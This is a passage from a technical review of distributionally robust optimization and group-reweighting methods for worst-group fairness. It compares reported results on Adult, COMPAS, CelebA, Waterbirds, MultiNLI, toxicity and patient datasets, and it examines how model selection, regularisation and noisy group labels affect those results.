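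Always guessing the larger racial group could therefore be right up to 90% of the time on Adult and 95% on the law school data. The trained model's accuracies for race were 90% and 94%, so the test doesn't establish that an adversary could find the racial groups. For sex, the model's 78% accuracy on COMPAS is no better than always guessing "male", since about 81% of the people are men. Its 58% on the law school data is little better than random guessing. The clearest success is its 84% on Adult, where always guessing "male" would be right about two thirds of the time.

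Other versions of ARL suggest that the labels mattered more than the groups in producing Black women's large gain on Adult. When the adversary received only race and sex, the AUC for Black women was 0.879, hardly above ERM's 0.875. Adding the correct labels raised it to 0.907, and ordinary ARL, which uses labels and features but not race or sex, reached 0.942. ARL seems to have helped Black women largely by giving more weight to people labeled as high-income, who make up only 23% of the dataset.

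Lahoti and colleagues also varied the share of women in Adult's training data and measured the AUC for women on an unchanged test set. ARL did better than ERM and DRO at every share. Surprisingly, ERM got worse as the share of women rose, but raising the share also removed information, because the researchers kept the dataset the same size by repeating women's records and dropping men's.

In 2024, Li and colleagues compared newer methods on versions of the same three datasets and on the CelebA celebrity photographs, where the task was to predict hair colour. They calculated the true share of the smallest group from the group labels and gave this figure to each group-blind method. One of these methods, Blind Pareto Fairness, gives more weight to examples with high losses but keeps a minimum weight for the rest.

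Their own method, intrinsic reweighting, asks whether learning from an example would also help the worst-off fraction $\alpha$. It compares gradients, the directions in which training would move the model's parameters:

$$w_i \propto \max\big(0,\; g_{\text{worst}}^{\top}\, g_i\big).$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for example $i$ and $g_{\text{worst}}$ is the average gradient for the examples with the highest losses. An easy example can get a large weight if it moves the model in the right direction, and a hard one can get none. The worst-group accuracies, averaged over ten runs, were:

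| Method | Adult | Law school | COMPAS | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared DRO | 69.7% | 56.1% | 47.7% | 45.9% |
| CVaR | 69.9% | 57.1% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| Blind Pareto Fairness | 76.9% | 75.9% | 56.4% | 90.3% |
| Intrinsic reweighting | 79.8% | 77.4% | 64.6% | 91.1% |
| A method that sees the groups | 81.2% | 78.7% | 63.9% | 91.6% |

Intrinsic reweighting came close to the method that is given the groups and slightly beat it on COMPAS. But the comparison doesn't include ERM, so it doesn't show whether any of these methods is better than ordinary training. The two unrestricted objectives are weak baselines. On Adult their overall accuracies were 76% and 75%, lower than the roughly 77% a classifier would get by predicting a low income for everyone. CVaR may do badly here because it learns from only about three people at a time, the worst 2.7% of a batch of 128.

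### Text and images

Michel and colleagues tested P-DRO, whose adversary is a language model, on BiasedSST, a dataset of film reviews that a classifier must label positive or negative. They added "so," to the start of 95% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones. A classifier that uses only this word is right 95% of the time but wrong about every review that breaks the pattern. The four groups are the combinations of label and presence of the word.

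They also used two collections of tweets labelled for toxic language. DWMW17 has about 25,000 tweets labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or "neither". FDCL18 has about 100,000 labelled "hateful", "abusive", "normal" or "spam". An automatic classifier sorted the tweets into four varieties of English, and each combination of variety and label counted as a group. Groups with fewer than 100 test tweets went into a single group.

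The successor method, RP-DRO (2022), uses a network that assigns weights directly. Michel and colleagues tested it on two text datasets, BiasedSST and FDCL18, and two image datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the text datasets, with average accuracy in brackets. All figures are means of five runs. The group-blind methods didn't use group labels in training or model selection.

| Method | BiasedSST | DWMW17 | FDCL18 |
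|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2% (95%) | 53% (69%) | 20% (82%) |
| Unrestricted DRO, Kullback-Leibler | 28% (92%) | 54% (71%) | 18% (81%) |
| P-DRO | 35% (84%) | 69% (70%) | 30% (80%) |
| RP-DRO | 51% (87%) | not tested | 54% (77%) |
| Group DRO with known groups | 68% (78%) | 75% (66%) | 55% (72%) |

P-DRO had a higher worst-group accuracy than unrestricted DRO on all three datasets, but its standard deviations between runs were 9 percentage points on BiasedSST and 10 on FDCL18. RP-DRO improved on P-DRO by a wide margin. On FDCL18, RP-DRO almost matched group DRO, and its standard deviation was under 2 points.

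On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water, worst-group accuracy was 73% for RP-DRO, 68% for ERM and 72% for unrestricted DRO with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The one-point difference between the two DRO methods is well within the variation between runs. On CelebA, with groups defined by hair colour and sex, worst-group accuracy was 56% for RP-DRO, 40% for ERM and 89% for group DRO, so RP-DRO closed only about a third of the gap between ERM and group DRO. Blond men, one of the groups on which ERM has low accuracy, make up 0.85% of the training photographs.

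The 2022 paper also compares ERM with three unrestricted objectives, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the chi-squared divergence and CVaR, on all four datasets. Their worst-group accuracy was higher than ERM's in seven of the twelve comparisons and lower in five, including all three on FDCL18.

The toxicity results are only indirect evidence about dialect. Each group is defined by both a dialect and a correct label, so one possible group is "hateful tweets in Hispanic-aligned English". Only about 5% of the tweets in FDCL18 are hateful, and a method can raise the lowest accuracy by predicting rare labels more often, without treating speakers of different dialects more equally. A major worry about toxicity detectors is that they flag harmless tweets by speakers of minority dialects, and worst-group accuracy doesn't isolate those errors. The dialect labels are themselves predictions,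 although they correlate strongly with people's self-reported race.

### Wrong labels and hard cases

An unrestricted adversary gives extra weight to high losses, whether they come from neglected people or from mistakes in the data. Lahoti and colleagues measured the effect by flipping a growing share of Adult's training labels at random, with DRO's minimum group size set to 20%. ARL and DRO performed about equally well for women as long as fewer than 20% of the labels were wrong, but DRO's AUC dropped sharply beyond that point. This is roughly what one would expect from the objective, because wrong labels can then fill the entire worst-off 20%.

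RP-DRO tolerated noise better in a similar experiment on BiasedSST. Michel and colleagues gave each training label a 10% chance of being replaced with a random one, which made about 5% of the labels wrong, since half of the random labels were right by chance. The unrestricted methods lost about 20 points of average accuracy, from 85% to 65%, while RP-DRO lost about 5. When the chance of replacement reached 50%, no method did better than random guessing. The researchers selected models by their worst-group accuracy on validation data, so the test doesn't show how well a developer without group labels would cope with noise.

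Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) argue in *DORO* that outliers explain much of DRO's poor performance on real data. On COMPAS, DRO was less accurate than ERM, both on average and for the worst group, and its accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. They trained an ERM model, removed the 200 training examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049. DRO was stable and performed well on the remaining data. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, DRO became inaccurate and unstable again, while ERM got only slightly worse.

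The second half of this experiment is more convincing than the first. Flipped labels are certainly wrong, but a person whose outcome an ERM model predicts poorly isn't necessarily an error in the data. Someone may reoffend despite a record that suggests low risk. Removing such people leaves a dataset that ERM already fits well, and if the people it fits poorly belong mostly to one group, the procedure mostly removes members of that group.

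Their method, DORO, discards suspected outliers during training instead of beforehand. For each batch it does the following:

1. Calculate every example's loss.
2. Set aside the fraction $\epsilon$ with the highest losses.
3. Calculate CVaR or the chi-squared score from the rest, and update the model to reduce it.

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 54% for ERM, 66% for CVaR and 72% for CVaR with DORO. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments with toxicity labels, the figures were 65%, 64% and 68%. On COMPAS, all three methods were within a percentage point of each other. DORO also improved chi-squared DRO on each dataset, though by less than a point on CelebA.

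Zhai and colleagues present this as a positive answer to Hashimoto and colleagues' open question of whether an algorithm can protect unknown groups and also resist outliers. The answer is partial because DORO identifies outliers only by the size of their losses. The smallest group in their version of CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the training data, and they often set $\epsilon$ to 1%. If that group had the highest losses, DORO could discard all of it. Their theory avoids this problem by assuming that removing the outliers leaves the clean data, but a developer who sees only losses can't tell which examples are outliers.

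They also used group labels to choose $\alpha$, $\epsilon$ and the point at which to stop training. These choices may have a large effect. CVaR's worst-group accuracy on COMPAS is 68% in their experiments and 49% in those of Li and colleagues, who fixed $\alpha$ at the smallest group's share. The two studies also define the groups differently and may have processed the data differently, so the choice of settings probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

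### Whether the gains contradict the proofs

In several of these experiments, training against an unrestricted adversary raised worst-group accuracy. This may seem to conflict with the proof that, under the 0-1 loss, such an adversary ranks classifiers by average error. The results can be checked against the proof directly, because CVaR under the 0-1 loss is the average error divided by $\alpha$, up to a maximum of 100%. Here are two of the largest gains, with $\alpha = 0.2$:

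| Dataset and training | Average error | CVaR of the 0-1 loss | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiasedSST, ERM | 4.9% | 25% | 98% |
| BiasedSST, Kullback-Leibler DRO | 7.6% | 38% | 72% |
| CelebA, ERM | 5.0% | 25% | 46% |
| CelebA, CVaR | 17.2% | 86% | 34% |

In both cases DRO reduced the error of the worst group on the evaluator's list but worsened the unrestricted score. A developer who compared the CelebA models by the CVaR of their errors would choose the ERM model, even though the DRO model was trained to minimise CVaR. These results are consistent with the proof, which doesn't establish how either classifier will perform on a particular group.

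The difference between the classifiers must come from something other than the 0-1 loss. One source is the surrogate loss combined with a limited model, as in the two-cluster simulation, where a straight line can't fit both groups perfectly and the logistic loss favours a compromise. The surrogate can also reduce accuracy. On Adult, Li and colleagues found that chi-squared DRO had a lower overall cross-entropy than Blind Pareto Fairness but was less accurate. It avoided very confident mistakes but left more people just on the wrong side of the decision threshold.

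DORO doesn't escape the proof by discarding outliers. If a classifier has an error rate $e$ above $\epsilon$, then under the 0-1 loss DORO sets aside only wrong answers, and the CVaR of the rest is

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{e - \epsilon}{\alpha\,(1-\epsilon)}\right).$$

This score never falls as $e$ rises, and it is 0 for any classifier with an error rate of $\epsilon$ or less. The classifier with the lowest average error therefore still has the lowest score or ties for it. DORO's advantage in the experiments must also depend on the surrogate loss or on how training proceeds.

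Stopping early matters most for large networks. A network that can fit every training example could in principle bring both the average and the worst-case loss close to zero, so the objective mainly affects how the network changes during training and how it performs on new data. When Zhai and colleagues trained on CelebA with CVaR, worst-group accuracy varied between rounds of training with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, compared with 9 for ERM. A researcher who uses group labels to pick the best round can get a good model even when training is very unstable.

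ERM's results depend on such choices too. Its worst-group accuracy on BiasedSST is 2% in the main comparison by Michel and colleagues, but 33% in their separate experiment on batch size, where its average accuracy is 92%. A different stopping point would probably explain the gap. Because 33% is higher than the 28% that unrestricted DRO achieved in the main comparison, we can't credit all of DRO's gain over ERM to its objective.

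The best settings also don't fit the usual justification for DRO, which requires $\alpha$ to be no larger than the share of the smallest group to be protected. On CelebA, where the smallest such group makes up 0.8% of the training data, DORO's worst-group accuracy was highest at an $\alpha$ of 25%. At that setting, the guarantee for hidden groups covers only those that make up at least a quarter of the population, so it can't explain any improvement DORO may have made for smaller groups.

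These experiments can therefore show gains only for the groups the evaluator chose. On BiasedSST, P-DRO improved results on the reviews that broke the planted pattern, but its average error was 16%, compared with 5% for ERM, so it must have done worse on some other reviews. An evaluator who grouped the reviews by length or subject might have reached a different conclusion. A developer without group labels can't even run the evaluator's test, which Lahoti and colleagues name as a limitation of the whole approach, including their own method.

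## Experiments that use group labels to train or choose the model

A developer who has group labels can train on worst-group loss, balance the groups in the training data, or keep whichever trained model does best on its worst group. In the experiments below, which date from 2018 to 2022, much of the improvement came from using group labels to choose the model. Training on worst-group loss added little beyond balancing the data, except on one dataset.

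### A method scored on its own objective

Hu and colleagues compared ERM and unrestricted DRO with their own structural DRO, whose adversary must weight whole categories. They trained linear models on cross-entropy, used a Kullback-Leibler ball with $\delta = 0.5$, and repeated each test on 50 random splits of the data. These are the results on the income dataset Adult, with the two income classes as the categories:

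| Method | Ordinary error | Structural adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.3% | 30.4% |
| Unrestricted DRO | 15.4% | 30.4% |
| Structural DRO | 18.7% | 19.1% |

If high earners make up about 23% of the data, these figures imply that ERM misclassifies roughly 40% of high earners and 8% of low earners. Structural DRO misclassifies about 19% of each group.

Structural DRO had a lower structural risk than ERM in 11 of 12 comparisons across eight datasets, some of which were tested with two kinds of category. Unrestricted DRO had a lower structural risk than ERM in only two. The exception among the structural DRO results was a set of satellite images with the class labels as categories. There, structural DRO had a structural risk of 39.6%, compared with 39.5% for ERM, and an ordinary error 7 percentage points higher than ERM's.

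This evidence is weaker than it looks because structural DRO was trained against the same categories, divergence and radius that defined the score, and Hu and colleagues say they expected it to win. The experiment confirms that a linear model can reduce structural risk by accepting more ordinary error, and that this carries over to new data. The increase in ordinary error can be large. On a letter-recognition task, structural risk fell from 52% to 43% while ordinary error rose from 17.5% to 34%.

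The income classes are also the labels the model predicts. A developer already has them for every training example, so the Adult result required no information about race or sex. The result also doesn't show whether any racial group or either sex got better predictions.

### Group labels used only to choose the model

Training produces many candidate models, one for each setting and each stopping point, and the developer has to keep one of them. Michel and colleagues measured how much this choice matters for P-DRO, their method with a language model as the adversary. On BiasedSST, the film reviews with a planted word, they trained with a single group of settings for 50 passes through the data and compared rules for when to stop:

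| Rule for choosing the stopping point | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Lowest average error | 0% |
| Lowest loss against the saved adversaries | 32% |
| Highest accuracy on the worst known group | 51% |

Choosing the model by average error favours one that relies on the planted word. Using the saved adversaries instead recovers much of the difference without group labels. The 51% is somewhat inflated because Michel and colleagues measured accuracy on the same validation data they used to pick the stopping point, so no other rule could have scored higher on those data.

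Group labels made less difference when used to choose the settings. Choosing by average error gave 31%, compared with 36% using the adversaries and 38% using group labels. The standard deviations were above 11 points, so these results don't establish which rule is best.

Michel and colleagues also repeated their toxicity experiments with group labels in the validation data only. These are the worst-group accuracies on the test data:

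| Method | FDCL18, no group labels | FDCL18, labels in validation | DWMW17, no group labels | DWMW17, labels in validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 19.6% | 34.1% | 53.2% | 53.2% |
| Unrestricted DRO, Kullback-Leibler | 17.5% | 43.1% | 54.1% | 49.4% |
| P-DRO | 30.3% | 47.6% | 69.1% | 63.1% |

On FDCL18, P-DRO did better than ERM when both had group labels in validation and when neither did. But ERM with labels did better than P-DRO without them, so giving labels only to ERM would have made the ordinary objective look better.

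The labels did not help on DWMW17, where P-DRO's accuracy fell by 6 points. That dataset is about a quarter the size of FDCL18 and has 12 groups, so some validation groups were probably too small to identify the best model reliably. Choosing by worst-group accuracy also lowered average accuracy on FDCL18, from 82% to 79% for ERM and from 81% to 70% for unrestricted DRO.

### Group DRO in networks that can fit everything

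Group DRO uses labels during training as well. The version by Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and raises it whenever the group's loss $R_g$ is high:

$$q_g \;\propto\; q_g \exp(\nu R_g),$$

where $\nu$ sets the speed of adjustment. The model then takes a training step on the weighted losses.

They tested this on Waterbirds, CelebA and a text dataset called MultiNLI. In all three, each group combines a correct label with an attribute that misleadingly predicts the label. The task in MultiNLI is to classify whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and the attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation such as "never". They used ResNet-50 for the images and BERT for the text, both large networks pretrained on other data.

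In ordinary training, these networks classified almost every training example correctly, including those in the smallest groups. There was then almost no worst-group loss left for Group DRO to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried two forms of regularisation, which stops a model from fitting the training data perfectly. One was a strong penalty on the squared size of the parameters, known as an $\ell_2$ penalty, and the other was early stopping. The worst-group test accuracies were:

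| Training | Waterbirds: ERM | Waterbirds: Group DRO | CelebA: ERM | CelebA: Group DRO | MultiNLI: ERM | MultiNLI: Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60% | 77% | 41% | 41% | 66% | 66% |
| Strong penalty | 21% | 85% | 38% | 87% | no figure | no figure |
| Early stopping | 7% | 86% | 25% | 88% | 66% | 78% |

Regularisation forces the model to fit some examples badly. ERM fits the rare groups badly because they barely affect the average loss, while Group DRO avoids this. Part of the gap in the lower rows therefore comes from ERM getting worse. A developer using ERM would have no reason to stop training on Waterbirds when worst-group accuracy is 7%, so the fair comparison is between the best version of each method. When both are tuned, Sagawa and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of 64% for ERM and 91% for Group DRO on Waterbirds, 48% and 89% on CelebA, and 66% and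 78% on MultiNLI.

The Group DRO figures for Waterbirds and CelebA include an adjustment for small groups, on which models tend to do worse with new data than in training. The adjustment adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's number of training examples and $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. On Waterbirds, with the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 85% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 97% to 94%.

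### Why weights can stop mattering

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explain mathematically why regularisation matters so much. They consider any method that trains on a weighted average of losses, even if the weights change at every step, which covers Group DRO and most other forms of DRO. For a linear model with the squared loss, each training step is

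$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_i q_i\, (\theta^\top x_i - y_i)\, x_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the weight of example $i$ and $\eta$ is the step size. The weights affect how much of each input $x_i$ the step adds to the parameters, but the step never adds anything else.

Suppose a model has three parameters, all starting at zero, and two training examples. The majority's example has input $(1, 0, 1)$ and correct output $1$, and the minority's has input $(0, 1, 1)$ and correct output $-1$. Throughout training, the parameters have the form $a(1,0,1) + b(0,1,1)$. Only $a = 1$ and $b = -1$ fit both examples, so training that fits both must end at $(1, -1, 0)$. Giving the minority ten times the weight makes the model fit the minority's example sooner but doesn't change the final parameters.

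Zhai and colleagues prove this for any number of examples, if the inputs are linearly independent and the training loss goes to zero. They extend it to very wide neural networks with the squared loss, for which the difference between the reweighted model's predictions and ERM's tends to zero as the width grows. Adding an $\ell_2$ penalty doesn't prevent this unless it is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. If the training loss still ends below $\epsilon$, the difference is at most on the order of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. For linear classifiers with the logistic loss, all such reweighting methods approach the boundary with the largest margin, which doesn't depend on the weights.

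The paper's title is broader than its theorems. They describe what happens after unlimited training, so they don't cover early stopping, which worked well for Group DRO. The result for wide networks without a penalty also assumes that every example's weight settles at a positive value, whereas CVaR gives zero weight to everyone outside the worst-off fraction. In the table above, Group DRO beat ERM by 17 points on Waterbirds even though both had fitted the training data perfectly. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that very wide networks may not represent ordinary ones, but argue that early stopping often brings no significant improvement over ERM in real applications.

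They suggest changing the loss so that the weights keep their influence, setting larger margins for smaller groups, or starting from a better pretrained model.

### Balancing the data instead

If Group DRO helps by giving rare groups more influence, a developer could get the same benefit by balancing the groups before training. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues tested this in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), using the three datasets above and the toxicity dataset CivilComments. They balanced the groups in two ways. Group subsampling discards examples until all groups are as small as the smallest, while group reweighting keeps all the data but samples each group equally often. They also balanced the classes alone, which doesn't require group labels in training.

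For each method they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times, and used group labels in the validation data to choose the best. These are some of the resulting worst-group test accuracies:

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.3% | 67.6% |
| Class reweighting | no | 86.1% | 82.9% | 67.5% | 68.0% |
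| Group reweighting | yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 72.0% | 69.6% |
| Group subsampling | yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 71.8% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 69.9% | 78.0% |

ERM does far better here than in the comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, scoring 86% instead of 64% on Waterbirds and 80% instead of 48% on CelebA. Both studies used worst-group validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, so the most likely explanation is the wider search here, which also varied the learning rate and batch size. Group DRO's lead over ERM shrinks from 28 points to under 2 on Waterbirds and from 41 to 7 on CelebA. ERM with better settings could therefore have achieved much of the improvement that the earlier study attributed to the objective.

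Subsampling did this well with very little data. The balanced Waterbirds training set has 56 photographs from each of the four groups, less than 5% of the original, yet it produced the highest accuracy in that column. This may reflect the dataset as much as the method. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the tasks may be too easy, and they used an image network already trained on a large collection of photographs.

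They then chose the models again by average validation accuracy, as a developer without group labels would have to. Averaged over the four datasets, worst-group accuracy changed as follows:

| Method | Chosen with group labels | Chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Class reweighting | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Group reweighting | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 68.4% |
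| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Using group labels only to choose among ERM models adds 15.6 points. Balancing the training groups as well adds about 5 more. Replacing balanced data with the worst-group loss adds about 2, all from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, Group DRO and group reweighting both average 81.3%, and subsampling averages 82.2%.

A developer with limited resources would do better to collect group labels for the validation data than for the training data. ERM with labels only in validation reached 73.5%, compared with 65.6% for Group DRO with labels only in training. Validation sets are usually much smaller, so labeling only the validation set could also reduce how much sensitive information the developer has to collect.

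Subsampling depends less on regularisation than the other methods do. With a weak penalty and no early stopping, its average accuracy fell by 1.5 points, compared with 12 for group reweighting and 10.3 for Group DRO. This fits the theory of Zhai and colleagues. Reweighting leaves every example in the training set, so a network that fits them all can reach the same solution as ERM. Subsampling removes most of the majority's examples, so the network no longer has to fit them.

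### The dataset on which the loss matters

The results on MultiNLI are the strongest evidence for the worst-group loss itself. Group DRO reached 78.0% worst-group accuracy, 8.4 points more than the best balancing method, and Sagawa and colleagues similarly found 77.7%. In their experiments, giving each group equal weight lowered worst-group accuracy slightly, from ERM's 66.4% to 64.8%.

Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for this dataset. Only about 7% of the sentence pairs have a negation in the second sentence, so a model can't do well by looking for negations and has to learn other patterns from the rest. Subsampling leaves 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs, which removes much of what the model could learn from. Equal weighting keeps all the pairs but gives examples from the smallest group much more weight, whether or not that group still has a high loss. Group DRO can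 shift weight away from a group once the model handles it well.

### The data mixture behind a worst-group objective

Some other fixed weights might have worked as well on MultiNLI. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, prove a general connection between the two approaches. At any local minimum $\theta^*$ of the worst-group loss, if the group losses are differentiable, there are non-negative weights $\lambda_g$ that add up to 1 and satisfy

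$$\sum_g \lambda_g \nabla R_g(\theta^*) = 0.$$

So when the groups are mixed in these proportions, the gradient of the average loss is also zero at $\theta^*$. If no such weights existed, some small change to the parameters would lower every group's loss at once, and $\theta^*$ could not be a minimum.

When the losses are convex, any point with zero gradient is a minimum, so the worst-group solution also minimises the average loss on that mixture. Suppose a model estimates a single number and its loss is the squared distance from each person's value. The majority's values average 0 and the minority's average 10. The minority's values are also noisier, which adds 20 to its average loss whatever the estimate. Leaving out the noise both groups share, the group losses are $\theta^2$ and $(10-\theta)^2 + 20$. The larger of the two is smallest at $\theta = 6$, where both are 36. ERM gives the same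 answer if the minority makes up 60% of the training data. With equal groups it gives 5, and with a minority of 10% it gives 1.

The worst-group objective yields the 60% without anyone having to guess it. Sagawa and colleagues point out that calculating the right weights in advance would require solving the worst-case problem.

But the 60% isn't obviously fairer than 50%. The extra weight compensates the minority for noise that no estimate can remove, at the majority's expense. Słowik and Bottou therefore discuss subtracting a calibration constant $r_g$ from each group's loss:

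$$\min_\theta \max_g \big(R_g(\theta) - r_g\big).$$

In the example, a constant of 20 for the minority brings the solution back to 5. If each group's constant is its best achievable loss, this is the regret objective discussed earlier. They also prove the converse, that any local minimum of the average loss on a mixture of the groups is a local minimum of the worst-group objective for some choice of constants. A developer can thus reach the same model by choosing a data mixture or by choosing constants. Either choice settles which differences between groups are acceptable, a judgement that doesn't follow from the mathematics.

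The connection is weaker for neural networks because their losses aren't convex. The point where the gradient is zero may be a maximum of the average loss, and Sagawa and colleagues construct a case in which no weighting of the groups leads to the worst-group solution. Słowik and Bottou suspect such cases are rare in large networks but say this needs more evidence.

Their illustration of DRO's benefits uses an artificial dataset, in which DRO raises the minority's accuracy from 58% to 82% and lowers the majority's from 97% to 83%. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports that average accuracy rises from 77.5% to 82.5%. But those figures are plain averages of the two groups' accuracies, which match accuracy in the whole population only if the groups are equally large. If the minority makes up less than about 37% of the population,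 overall accuracy falls. DRO may still be worth using, but this example shows a trade-off between the two groups.

### Patient records

The benchmarks above contain misleading correlations that a model can learn to ignore, and their worst-off groups are, for example, blond men or waterbirds on land. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* bears more directly on the claim of justice, because its groups are patients divided by race and ethnicity, sex or age. The researchers used records of 212,140 patients from Stanford's hospitals to predict death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 30 days. They used two other databases, of 21,139 and 30,680 patients, to predict deaths in intensive care.

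The study compared ordinary ERM on all patients with training a separate model for each group, sampling the groups equally, choosing models by their performance on their worst group, and five versions of Group DRO. With few exceptions, none of these alternatives did better than ordinary ERM for any group, including the worst-off. On the intensive-care databases, ERM was the best method throughout.

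The exceptions were small and mostly concerned calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. In models that predicted deaths at Stanford, for example, equal sampling reduced the average calibration error for Black patients from 0.65 to 0.30 percentage points. Choosing models by their worst-group AUC raised the overall AUC by about 0.007 but didn't raise the worst-group AUC.

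The results by age show why worst-group loss can be a poor guide. For predicting death, the AUC was 0.73 both for patients aged 18 to 29 and for those aged 75 to 89, the lowest of any age group. But 0.7% of the younger group died, compared with 4.1% of the older group. A model that simply predicted each group's death rate for everyone in it would have a cross-entropy of about 0.04 for the younger patients and 0.17 for the older ones. Judged by worst-group loss, the older patients would therefore appear much worse served, even though the model ranks patients by risk equally poorly within each group.

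Group DRO across age groups reduced AUC and worsened calibration, particularly for younger patients. The version that subtracts the loss due to each group's death rate did the least damage, and the version that uses AUC to set the group weights did the most, so changing the metric does not reliably fix the problem either.

One likely reason group labels helped so little here is that the models were flexible and, for the Stanford data, received race, sex and age as inputs. They could already make different predictions for different groups, so there was less conflict between groups for a new objective to resolve. The researchers caution that experiments with simpler models, smaller datasets or more extreme imbalances might reveal benefits that theirs missed.

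The tests could also have missed modest improvements, though the study is good evidence against large, consistent ones. Stanford's records include 8,189 Black patients, of whom about 160 died, and only a quarter of the patients were in the test data. An AUC for Black patients is therefore based on roughly 40 deaths, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.77 to 0.87.

The failure of separate models also complicates Słowik and Bottou's advice, which is to train a model on each group alone to find the best performance achievable for that group, and to use DRO only if that performance is acceptable. With limited data, a model trained on everyone can do better for a small group than one trained on that group alone, because much of what it learns from other patients still applies. The group's own model then performs below the best achievable level. Where performance remains poor, the researchers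 who studied patient data recommend collecting more data from the group or recording features that make its outcomes easier to predict, and neither requires a worst-case objective.

### When the group labels are wrong

All of these methods protect the groups in the records, which may not be the real ones. People may decline to reveal their religion or sexual orientation, and a developer may have to guess group membership from a postcode or a photograph. Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, calculate how much harm wrong labels can do. If the labels leave a group's recorded size unchanged but miss a share $\gamma$ of its true members, then for any measure that varies by at most 1 between people,

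$$\text{true group's average} \;\le\; \text{recorded group's average} + \gamma.$$

Suppose 100 people in a population of 1,000 belong to a minority. The labels miss 20 of them and wrongly include 20 members of the majority. If a classifier has an error rate of 20% on the recorded minority, its error rate on the true minority could be as high as 40%, if it is right about the 20 people wrongly included and wrong about the 20 people missed. For the majority, 20 people are only about 2% of the group, so the true error rate can be at most about 2 percentage points higher than the recorded one. The same number of wrong labels therefore creates far more uncertainty for small groups, which are often the ones the developer wants to protect.

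One of Wang and colleagues' two remedies uses DRO within each recorded group. The adversary may replace up to a share $\gamma$ of the group with any other examples from the population. Under the 0-1 loss, it will swap correctly classified people for misclassified ones, which adds $\gamma$ to the group's error rate as long as there are enough misclassified people to swap in. The method therefore amounts to lowering the limit on the recorded group's error rate by $\gamma$. To guarantee a true error rate of at most 20% in the example, the classifier would have to make no errors on the recorded minority. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be too conservative.

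The other remedy uses a small dataset containing both true and recorded membership to estimate how many people in each recorded group belong to the minority. The adversary can then consider only group assignments that match those estimates. Suppose the classifier makes only 9 errors on the 900 people recorded as majority. It can then have misclassified at most 9 of the 20 minority members recorded as majority, so the true minority's error rate is at most 29% rather than 40%. In two case studies, both remedies met the fairness criteria for the true groups on average, but training on the recorded groups alone did not.

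Wrong labels affect evaluation as much as training. On FDCL18, Michel and colleagues used an automatic classifier's guesses of dialect both to train Group DRO and to test it. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy of 55% is therefore its accuracy on the tweets the classifier assigned to that group. If the classifier missed 20% of the group's true members and included an equal number of non-members, accuracy for the true group could be from 35% to 75%.
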